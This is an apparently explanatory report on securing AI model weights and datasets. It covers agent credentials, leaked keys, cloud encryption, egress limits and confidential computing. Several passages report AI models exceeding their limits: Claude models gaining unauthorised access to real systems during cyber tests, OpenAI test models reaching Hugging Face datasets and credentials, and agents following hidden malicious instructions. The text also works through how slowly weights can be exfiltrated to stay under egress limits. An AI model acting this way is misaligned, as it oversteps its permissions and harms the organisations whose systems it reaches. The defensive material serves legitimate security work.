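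An agent's needs vary from task to task, so it is tempting to let it use the account of whoever started it. It would then have far more access than it needs, and the logs would not show whether the person or the agent had acted. A safer rule is:

agent's rights = rights of the person who starts it ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only the rights that appear in both sets. Suppose Mika, when she was a researcher, asked an agent to fix a bug in the program that loads training data. Mika could read all the training code and query the model, but the task required only reading the loading program, editing a separate copy and running tests on made-up data. The access system gives the agent a one-hour credential for those actions. The agent works under its own name, with Mika recorded as the person responsible, and an engineer reviews its changes before they take effect.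 If it starts other agents, they can't have more rights than it has.

ISO recommends "appropriately segregated approval and independent ongoing oversight" for non-human identities. Mika should not both create an agent's identity and approve its rights, and someone outside her team should oversee how the agent uses them. But if 125 staff each start ten agents a day, nobody can examine 1,250 requests properly. The developer can instead have people approve a set of permissions for each common type of task, let software issue the credentials, and reserve individual approval for requests that involve critical assets. An agent should not count as one of the two people in multi-party authorisation, because whoever controls its instructions could then control both approvals.

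These limits need to hold even when an agent behaves badly, for example by following malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If an agent doesn't need the internet, the developer should block its connection rather than rely on the agent's judgement.

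### Leaked keys and tokens

Programs usually prove their identity with keys or tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords. Programmers sometimes publish code that contains them. Anyone who finds a working key can use the program's access rights without the identity check or approval that Mika faced.

The security company Wiz searched for such leaks on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except for the few with no presence on the site. Wiz's *Exposure Report* gives verified leaks for 65% of the companies it searched. Wiz checked the companies' main pages, old versions of code, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal pages. One of the companies with a leak had no public code repositories.

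At one unnamed company, a token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys belonging to its employees exposed the training data for many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach them or received no response. But the 65% figure counts any company with at least one verified leak, regardless of what the leaked key gave access to, so it does not measure how many companies exposed their most valuable models.

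GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets in code changes on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. The number of code changes rose 43%, so leaks per change fell by about 6%. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81%, to about 1.28 million.

Code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public changes. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because people decide which changes to accept and can override its warnings. The projects may also differ, since people who use a coding agent may be more likely to build software that needs keys for AI services.

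In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A token that expires after an hour would usually be useless by the time a stranger found it. For keys that have to last longer, the developer can search its code for leaked ones and replace them. It also needs to search places such as the messaging service Slack, because about 28% of the incidents GitGuardian studied began entirely outside code repositories. To decide which keys to replace first, the developer needs a record of its non-human identities, their owners and what each identity can access.

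### Access through contractors and suppliers

People outside a developer's own staff may also be allowed to use its models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited an anonymous source and documents it had viewed.

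*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives more details from Bloomberg's reporting. One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor. The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

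These reports describe unauthorised use of the model, not theft of its weights. Anthropic could end such use by closing the route to the model, but it could not stop someone from using a stolen copy of the weights. Still, if the reports are right, the contractor had more access than the work required. Guessing the model's location also should not have let the group use it, because a system that checks permission for every query refuses unauthorised people even if they know where the model is.

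Limiting a model to selected organisations can still leave it open to many people. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with its launch partners and more than 40 additional organisations. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen. A leak can be likely even when each user poses little risk. If each of 2,000 users had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China had already breached the model, but he based this on how easily the group got in and offered no direct evidence.

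Attackers can also get in through suppliers' software. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal data in less than 12 hours through other companies' business software. The data included meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

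According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached its model weights or the code of its AI systems. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and judged that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

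Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, so research know-how can leak this way even when the weights are inaccessible. Under the highest-score rule, a developer's messaging system would probably belong in a high tier, so the developer would have to restrict which outside programs can connect to it.

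## Storing weights and datasets in the cloud

Access rules protect a file only if the storage system enforces them, and for many developers that system belongs to a cloud provider. ABEJA states that it keeps data on highly secure cloud servers. This could refer to the provider's guarded buildings and certified processes, or to the settings ABEJA chose for its own files. The statement doesn't describe those settings, which determine who can download a file.

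### How provider and customer divide the work

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, according to its *Shared Responsibility Model*. It calls this security "of" the cloud. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which means protecting what they put there. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one, has to update the machine's operating system and configure its firewall. With the storage service S3, AWS manages the operating system, but customers still have to classify their data, choose encryption options and set permissions.

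AWS is responsible for preventing the theft of disks from its data centres, and the developer is responsible for controlling who can read its files. If an engineer at the developer accidentally makes the checkpoints public, the storage service is working as designed when it delivers them to anyone who requests them. AWS and the developer divide responsibility for logging in the same way. According to the certification body DQS, the provider offers logging tools, but the customer has to switch them on, configure them, keep the logs and review them.

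A provider's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the provider's side. On its ISO page, AWS tells customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", because the certificate covers AWS's own security management process for specified services and data centres. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 overview* says that Azure customers can use Azure's certificate as evidence in their own certification, but need an assessor to examine their own controls. An audit of the provider does not cover a customer's permissions, which the customer can change at any time.

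The customer also has to check that the certificate covers the service it uses. In June 2026, AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* listed Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models, but excluded Bedrock Marketplace.

Control A.5.23 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services, in line with the organisation's own security requirements. ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1* adds that organisations need to define the responsibilities of both provider and customer. The control doesn't prescribe any particular setting.

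Two companion standards go further. ISO/IEC 27017 gives guidance on cloud security to both customers and providers. ISO (2026) published its second edition in July. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27017* (2026), it adds four controls to the 93 in ISO/IEC 27002. Two cover the division of roles, one covers the separation of customers who share the same machines, and one covers the unauthorised use of cloud services. ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data that a public cloud provider processes on a customer's behalf, so it is relevant to the example developer's recorded conversations with customers, but much less to its weights. ISO (2025) published the third edition in August 2025, though AWS's list of certificates still referred to the 2019 edition ten months later.

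### From a private bucket to an encrypted file

Suppose the example developer wants to store its final weights, a 140-gigabyte file, in a bucket, which is a named container for files in a cloud storage service.

An organization that stores weights or datasets in the cloud first makes the storage bucket private, so that the service refuses requests from anyone without permission. It also blocks public access for the whole account, so that an engineer can't make a bucket public by mistake. These settings stop strangers who scan the internet for open storage, but not someone with a stolen login.

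Next, the developer writes an access policy that lets the serving program read the final weights and lets the training program add new checkpoints but not overwrite or delete old ones. Anyone who steals the training program's credentials can't destroy earlier checkpoints, although they could still fill the bucket with worthless files.

The third layer is network isolation. The developer sets the bucket to accept requests only from the developer's private network, so a thief with a stolen login also needs access to a machine inside that network. Isolation doesn't stop a malicious program already running there, such as a research job that nobody reviewed properly.

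The fourth layer is encryption at rest, which Google Cloud's *Default encryption at rest* defines as encryption that helps protect data on disks or backup media. A program generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt the file. A key service then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key:

encrypted weights = Encrypt(weights, data key)

wrapped key = Encrypt(data key, master key)

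The developer stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped key together, and discards the plain data key. To read the weights, a program retrieves both and sends the wrapped key to the key service. The service unwraps it and returns the data key, which the program uses to decrypt the weights. According to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, the master key never leaves the key service.

This arrangement makes a hardware security module practical, because the module has to process only the data key instead of all 140 gigabytes. With AES-256, a common encryption method, that key is 32 bytes long. Government guidance that IARDC reposts recommends isolating weight storage "aggressively", for example in a protected vault, a highly restricted zone or a hardware security module. Hardware security modules generally hold keys and are too small for a large model's weights, so in practice the developer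 would keep the master key in the module and the encrypted weights elsewhere.

Someone who steals a disk or recovers a discarded one gets the encrypted weights and perhaps the wrapped key, but can't read either without the master key. This protection is valuable but now standard. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, S3 has automatically encrypted all new files since January 2023. A company that has done nothing but upload its weights to S3 can therefore truthfully state that it encrypts them at rest.

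Encryption at rest does not protect files from anyone using an account that has permission to decrypt them. Amazon S3 decrypts a file for any user with a valid login and the right permissions, and AWS notes that a shared link works the same way whether or not the file is encrypted. A thief who logs in as an engineer with read access to the weights can therefore read them, and so can a dishonest engineer with that access.

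### Who controls the master key

Encryption is more useful when a developer controls the master key separately from the files. The main options for doing this differ in who runs the key service and who decides how to use the key.

| Arrangement | Who controls the master key | Who can obtain readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's default key | The provider | Anyone with permission to read the file |
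| Developer's key in the provider's software | The developer, through the provider's key service | Anyone with permission to read the file and use the key |
| Developer's key in the provider's hardware security module | The developer, through the provider's hardware | The same people, but copying the master key itself is much harder |
| Key in an outside system | The developer or another company | The same people, provided the outside system agrees to each request |

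With default encryption, the provider generates and manages the keys, and may use the same keys for several customers, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*. A developer that creates its own key can grant permission to use it separately from permission to read the storage bucket. If somebody opens the bucket to the public by mistake, strangers still can't read the weights, because they don't have permission to use the key.

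Google Cloud's *Data encryption* explains that customers can keep keys and buckets in separate projects, or administrative areas. The example developer could let three of its six storage administrators manage the bucket and the other three manage the keys. An administrator would then need a partner from the other group to open the weights. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 possible pairs, compared with 15 when any two of the six could change the access rules together.

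Keeping the key outside the provider's systems gives the developer more control. Google Cloud lets customers use keys that a third party's system stores and manages. The developer can then refuse to unwrap the data key, even if the request came from the provider's staff or resulted from a court order to the provider. This improves confidentiality but reduces availability, because the serving program can't load the weights if the outside system fails. The provider's machines still hold readable weights while the model runs, unless confidential computing protects them.

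When a customer changes a bucket's default encryption to use a key in AWS's key service, files already in the bucket keep their old encryption. If the developer had saved 20 checkpoints before the switch, it would have to copy all 20 back into the bucket to encrypt them under the new key.

Key rotation, which means replacing the master key's secret material at intervals, does not protect data whose data key has leaked. AWS warns that rotation neither changes the data keys nor re-encrypts the data. If a faulty program writes the data key for the final weights into a log, anyone who finds it can still decrypt the weights after the developer rotates the master key. The developer needs to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete the old encrypted version, but this does not help if a thief has already copied that version. Rotation does limit how much data depends on any one version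 of the master key, though AWS argues that the design of its key service already greatly reduces the risks that rotation is meant to address.

### Logs, backups and deletion

Every program has to call the key service to unwrap the data key, so the service's log is a useful record of who opened the weights. The serving program might normally make 40 such requests a day as machines restart, and research jobs might make another five. A request from an unfamiliar account stands out among 45 entries but could easily be missed among millions of ordinary storage requests. The log doesn't prevent theft, since a thief needs the data key only once, but an alert within minutes may let the developer cut off a download before it finishes.

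The developer should keep the logs in an account that its storage administrators can't alter. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends backup storage that nobody can change, especially for log data. The same technique protects checkpoints from an attacker who wants to destroy them or demand a ransom. The developer can store a copy in a different region and account, with a lock that blocks changes and deletion for 90 days. The copy needs the same read restrictions as the original, because otherwise a thief can steal the backup instead.

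Encryption creates another way to lose the weights. If an administrator deletes the master key, nobody can read the weights or any backup whose data key was encrypted with it. Deleting a master key should therefore require multi-party authorisation, even at a company that lets a single administrator delete ordinary files. The developer should also test that it can restore a backup and that the necessary key still decrypts it.

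Deleting a checkpoint may leave older versions and backups behind. The developer can make all encrypted copies unreadable at once by destroying the master key that protects them. Rotating the key doesn't do this, because AWS keeps all previous versions of a key until the customer deletes the key itself. Destroying a master key also makes every other file it protects unreadable, so the developer has to plan ahead and give a separate key to each group of files that it may want to delete together.

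A 90-day lock on personal data can delay a deletion that a customer has requested. A separate key for each dataset doesn't fully solve the problem, because destroying the key would erase the data of every customer in that dataset. The developer could use a key for each customer, but would then have to manage many more keys. Guidance on AI data from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists secure deletion among the measures for operating and monitoring an AI system.

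RAND recommends tracking decommissioned hardware, such as worn-out disks, and destroying it securely so that nobody can recover weights from it. In a public cloud, the provider is responsible for this, and the customer has to rely on the provider's audits.

### RAND's storage controls as a checklist

RAND lists security controls for model weights in a playbook for organisations that build or use AI. Each control has a code, in which MW stands for model weights. The right-hand column shows how the example developer could carry out each control.

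| Control | What RAND recommends | What the example developer does |
|---|---|---|
| MW.SSI-1 | Store weights on secure servers, not local devices | Keeps them in the private bucket and blocks copying to laptops |
| MW.SSI-2 | Isolate weight storage from outside access | Puts the bucket in an account that holds nothing for the public |
| MW.NSC-1 and MW.NSC-2 | Restrict network access and separate systems that process weights | Accepts requests only from the training and serving networks |
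| MW.CPMW-1 and MW.CPMW-2 | Encrypt weights during generation, storage and transfer | Encrypts each checkpoint as the training program saves it |
| MW.CPMW-3 | Use hardware-based encryption at rest | Keeps the master key in a hardware security module |
| MW.ISM-1 | Configure systems securely | Compares actual settings with approved ones every hour |
| MW.ISM-2 | Keep a central inventory of models in use | Links each stored file to its row in the asset register |
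| MW.BR-1 | Back up weights regularly in secure locations | Keeps a locked copy in another region |
| MW.DIDV-1 and MW.DIDV-2 | Check the integrity of weights regularly, using hashes and signatures | Checks the file's hash before the serving program loads it |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can reveal tampering with the weights only if an attacker can't replace the hash too, so the developer stores it separately or signs it.

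RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also has a shorter list of six controls for weights, with access by role and privilege first, storage on secure servers third and hardware-based encryption last. RAND ordered the controls by how much risk they could reduce, which it estimated from a weighted sum of the threats each addresses. The calculation draws on general catalogues of threats, not on how often each control has stopped a theft, and RAND presents the order only as a starting point. But the order does fit the way cloud storage works, because good encryption can't compensate for permissions that let too many people request decryption.

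The codes help make sure that nothing has been forgotten, but most of the controls are as brief as those in Annex A. "Secure servers", for example, could mean a heavily monitored system or an ordinary one with a password.

### The over-broad link at Microsoft

A single link can bypass most of these layers. Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub and told readers to download them through a link to Azure storage. In June 2023 Wiz discovered that the link opened the entire storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

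The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that specifies which files its holder can use, what they can do with them and for how long. Users can create the type of token involved here on their own computers with the account's key, so Azure had no record of it. An administrator who inspected the storage account would have seen a private account.

The token also gave full control rather than read-only access, so a stranger could have replaced the published models. Their file format can carry program code, so people who downloaded a doctored model might have run an attacker's software. The researchers had published the token in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to October 2051. The private data were exposed for almost three years.

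Microsoft (2023) cut off access two days after Wiz reported the problem. It found that no customer data had been exposed and no other internal services were at risk. Its scanning system had detected the link, but Microsoft had treated the finding as a false positive.

Encryption at rest doesn't protect against such a link, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone who presents a valid token. Hourly checks of the account's settings would not have detected the link, since the token wasn't part of those settings. Restricting the account to Microsoft's own network would have blocked all outsiders, including the people for whom the researchers had published the models.

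Wiz recommends a separate storage account for files that a company shares with outsiders. This would have prevented the leak of the backups however the researchers had configured the token. Microsoft recommends that tokens cover as few files and operations as possible and expire within an hour. That limit works for sending a dataset to a partner but not for a permanent download page. For published weights, a public, read-only bucket that contains nothing else is better.

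Wiz also notes that customers have to switch on logging for each storage account, and pay more for it when an account is busy. A research team that wants to share a few files quickly has little reason to switch it on. A developer can solve this by having its security team create all storage accounts from a template with logging already on. The template can also disable tokens that anyone with the account's key can create unnoticed.

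### GPU clouds, model hubs and other suppliers

A developer's files rarely stay with one provider. To train or run a large model, the developer may rent machines from a company that specialises in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Programs often copy the weights from the bucket to each machine's local disk to load them faster. With 64 machines, there may be 64 more copies, and the bucket's access policy doesn't protect any of them.

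The developer therefore needs to know whether the GPU provider encrypts local disks and wipes them before the next customer arrives, and whether the provider's support staff can log in to the machines. The developer should delete the weights itself before returning a machine, since it can't check what happens afterwards. It may also be responsible for updating the operating system and setting up the firewall, as it would be with a virtual machine on AWS.

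A GPU provider may rent space in another company's data centre and use a third company's software to manage the machines. IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27017 for treating cloud services as a relationship between one provider and one customer, when a chain of companies often supplies them. The developer may have a contract only with the first company in the chain. It can ask that company to name its subcontractors and pass on the same security requirements, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to insist.

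Developers also keep models on hubs, which are websites for storing and sharing models and datasets. Hubs can hold both private and public files. The developer controls who may see its files through account settings and access tokens, but the hub controls the servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI models under internal testing gained unauthorised access in July 2026 to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face, a large model hub. Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models.

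A developer can encrypt a private model with its own key before uploading it, so that anyone who breaks into the hub gets only unreadable data. The hub then can't run the model or scan it for malicious code, so it is little more than a backup site. For a critical asset such as unreleased weights, the developer may reasonably decide not to use a hub at all.

Datasets often reach more companies than weights do, because outside firms collect, clean and label them. Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) advises those who develop, use, maintain, govern or secure AI to "Know Your Supplier". It also urges policymakers to consider every kind of data in the supply chain, including data used in areas such as transport safety and drug discovery. RAND's baseline controls include rigorous vetting of data vendors, mainly to prevent poisoned data. To protect confidentiality, the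 developer must also ask where a supplier stores the data, who can read them and when it deletes them. Each supplier's copy should have its own entry in the asset register, with the same tier as the original.

A.5.23 also covers leaving a service. If the master key can't leave the old provider's key service, the developer has to decrypt its files and encrypt them again under a new key before it closes the account. Otherwise, any encrypted backups it keeps elsewhere may become permanently unreadable. After moving and checking the files, it can delete the old copies, revoke the provider's access and destroy the old key.

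Destroying a key doesn't protect data sent to a labelling company, because the company's staff have to be able to read it. The developer can demand written confirmation that the company has deleted its copy, but usually can't verify it. The developer can limit the damage by sending less data. If a labelling job needs 5,000 conversations, the developer can send only those, with customers' names removed, and keep the rest of the dataset in its own bucket.

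## Limiting copies and outbound traffic, and protecting weights in use

Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a program has to decrypt them before it can run the model. When the example developer's service starts, it loads the decrypted weights into GPU memory, where they stay until the service stops. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that a finished model is more exposed than one in training, because its weights stay the same over millions of requests and developers often copy them to rented machines in many data centres, where they control the software but not the hardware. Training keeps changing the weights and usually takes place on a few tightly managed clusters.

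The developer can keep fewer copies of the weights, limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, and run the model on hardware whose memory the machine's operator can't read.

### Keeping fewer copies

The asset register has one row for the final weights, however many copies exist. To control the copies, the developer also needs a location register that records where each one is, who needs it and when to delete it. If the developer serves its 70-billion-parameter model from 64 rented machines, the location register might start with 133 entries: the main file in the bucket, a backup, a copy on each machine's local disk, another in each machine's GPU memory, and a compressed test copy on each of three laptops.

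Loading the weights straight from the bucket into the machines' memory eliminates the 64 disk copies. Each machine then needs about two minutes to fetch the 140-gigabyte file at 10 gigabits per second, and can't restart while the bucket is unavailable. Once staff have also deleted the laptop copies, 66 copies remain, 64 of them in memory that is erased when the machines lose power. To find unregistered copies, the developer can search its disks for unexpected files larger than a gigabyte, since even a compressed copy exceeds that size.

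Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants US AI developers to be able to withstand top-priority attacks by states. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected companies to increasingly restrict weights to data centres. Researchers can work without a local copy if they run their experiments remotely and see only text and charts on their laptops.

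Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. A rule that allows only approved destinations is more reliable than one that blocks files labeled "critical", because it also stops a compressed copy that has lost its label. Anthropic also lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid.

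The serving system can keep the weights file away from the model's users. A user's question goes to a gateway, a separate program that checks the user's permission and passes the text to a machine that holds the weights. That machine accepts connections only from the gateway, can't open connections to the internet, and has no command that returns a file. An attacker who takes over the gateway can query the model but has to break into a second machine to reach the weights.

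When a model runs on another company's machines, the developer needs that company to protect it similarly. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic says it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, code review by several people and approval for access. The company expects this to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name.

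### How long it takes to steal the weights

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network or data centre in a given time. It can't stop an attacker from reaching the weights, but it can make copying them so slow that the developer has time to respond. Two formulas show how much time it gains:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

time = size ÷ rate

At 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter, the developer's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so a thief could copy the file in about 19 minutes. If outbound traffic were limited to 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take about 39 hours.

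| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 39 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 5.8 days |

A thief inside the network can compress the weights to 4 bits before sending them, so the developer should plan for the smallest useful version of the model, whatever format the developer uses. If security staff need 24 hours to notice and stop a theft, a thief limited to 1 megabyte per second can send out 86 gigabytes. That is about a sixth of the compressed trillion-parameter model, but more than twice the size of the compressed 70-billion-parameter model, which the thief would finish copying in about 10 hours. To make each theft take at least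 a day, the developer would need to limit outbound traffic to about 5.8 megabytes per second for the large model and 0.4 for the small one.

Limits on outbound traffic therefore protect large models far better than small ones, and they hardly protect the developer's other secrets. At 1 megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out a 200-megabyte adapter in just over three minutes. Thiergart notes that a secret algorithm may be only a couple of lines of code.

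A service that returns only text can work under a tight limit. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 1 megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens per second, though formatting and encryption use some of that. Video services and companies with hundreds of millions of users need much more. Such a company might divide its service among several clusters, each with its own limit. But if ten clusters each hold a full copy of the weights and can send 1 megabyte per second, an attacker who controls all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each and cut the time needed to steal it from 39 hours to less than four. Extra copies therefore also weaken the egress limit, unless the developer caps the combined traffic.

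When the developer moves the model to a new data centre, the two people who authorise the copy can also approve a temporary exception to the limit. The developer has to enforce the limit on equipment that the cluster's administrators can't reconfigure, because otherwise an attacker who has taken over the cluster would raise the limit.

A thief can avoid triggering an alarm by sending the weights out slowly. At 0.1 megabytes per second, the compressed 70-billion-parameter model would take four days to transfer and the compressed trillion-parameter model would take 58. The developer therefore needs to total outbound traffic over weeks as well as seconds. A network limit also can't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the developer still has to keep the weights off portable storage and control who enters the data centre.

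### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security than its earlier models. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic.

Many of the more than 100 controls that Anthropic announced at the time followed established practice at other companies, but it described this one as more unusual and experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected, even after significantly compromising its other systems, but it did not claim to have reached that point. Setting limits had already improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

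In February 2026, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and said they made stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. According to the commentary on its August report, the limits were still on the list, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. None of these accounts gives the maximum transfer rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal a Claude model. Publishing the rates would also help an attacker plan a theft that stays below them.

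Anthropic regards egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much productivity it would lose under extreme security practices, though it had not focused on corresponding physical controls. It planned to deploy isolated systems for running models "in the near future".

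Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers its service produces come from a specific set of weights. The stated aim is to protect the integrity of the answers, but the check could also help detect theft of the weights. An attacker might disguise pieces of the weight file as ordinary answers, and the check could flag them as text the model would not have produced. As part of this work, Anthropic now digitally signs all tokens that pass between its internal systems.

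### Attestation and protected hardware

Keeping fewer copies of the weights and limiting outbound traffic do not stop the operator of a rented machine from reading its memory. Some developers have reason to worry about this. According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate espionage teams covers those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services offer Claude models.

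Confidential computing means running a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The example developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer stores the encrypted weights in its bucket and approves one version of the serving software. It records a measurement of that version, which is a hash of the software.
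2. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds, and measures the software that the machine loads.
3. The processor signs its measurement, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's key service traces the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA and compares the measurement with the approved one. If everything matches, it sends the data key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine.
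5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

If a provider's administrator starts a modified version of the software, the measurement won't match and the key service will withhold the key. If the administrator copies the memory of the approved virtual machine, the copy contains only encrypted data.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version has a flaw that lets an attacker send files out, the hardware will run it anyway. The developer therefore still needs limits on outbound traffic, and should require two people to approve any new measurement so that one dishonest engineer acting alone can't approve a program that copies the weights.

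According to Jain and colleagues, the special hardware also doesn't protect the ordinary networks between racks of machines, and one unprotected machine in a group is enough to break the group's protection. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found another gap in NVIDIA's B300 machines, which let several customers use separate groups of GPUs on a shared internal network. The provider runs the software that controls this network, and customers can't use attestation to verify the software's identity or settings.

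### The cost in speed

How much confidential computing slows a model depends heavily on the software. Three teams measured this in 2026 by running the same work with the protection on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single rented GPU for Anonym, part of Mozilla, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The other two teams were Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai. Both companies work on confidential computing and probably benefit if it looks practical.

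| Team | GPU | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Serving models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving several models | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving with tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

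Wang and colleagues themselves report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity a developer needs to make up for the loss. They also found that users waited 22% longer for the first token from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one. They advise developers with a similar setup to reserve 15–25% more capacity at first and then test their own workload.

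Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main work of a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between the processor and the GPU. On the B300, the transfer rate from processor to GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and small transfers that normally overlap ran one at a time.

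Asad and Grunseid found that, with protection on, each command sent to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Their test program sent about 181 commands per step, and protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording all the commands and submitting them together reduced this to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing one scheduling setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by transferring its weights through several protected channels at once.

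The 1–3% figure is therefore plausible for a developer that tunes its software, but one that only switches on the protection should expect to lose much more. If the example developer needs 64 machines without protection, it would need two more at a loss of 3%, but 14 more at the 21.1% gap that Wang and colleagues measured for their larger model. None of the tests is a complete guide to a large service. Wang and colleagues switched off a security feature called Secure Boot, Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes.

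Major cloud providers and chip manufacturers already sell confidential computing, but Jain and colleagues state that most models still run without it. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. It names joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic that aim to close this gap. The obstacles include managing keys for many machines and the lack of a common attestation format across manufacturers.

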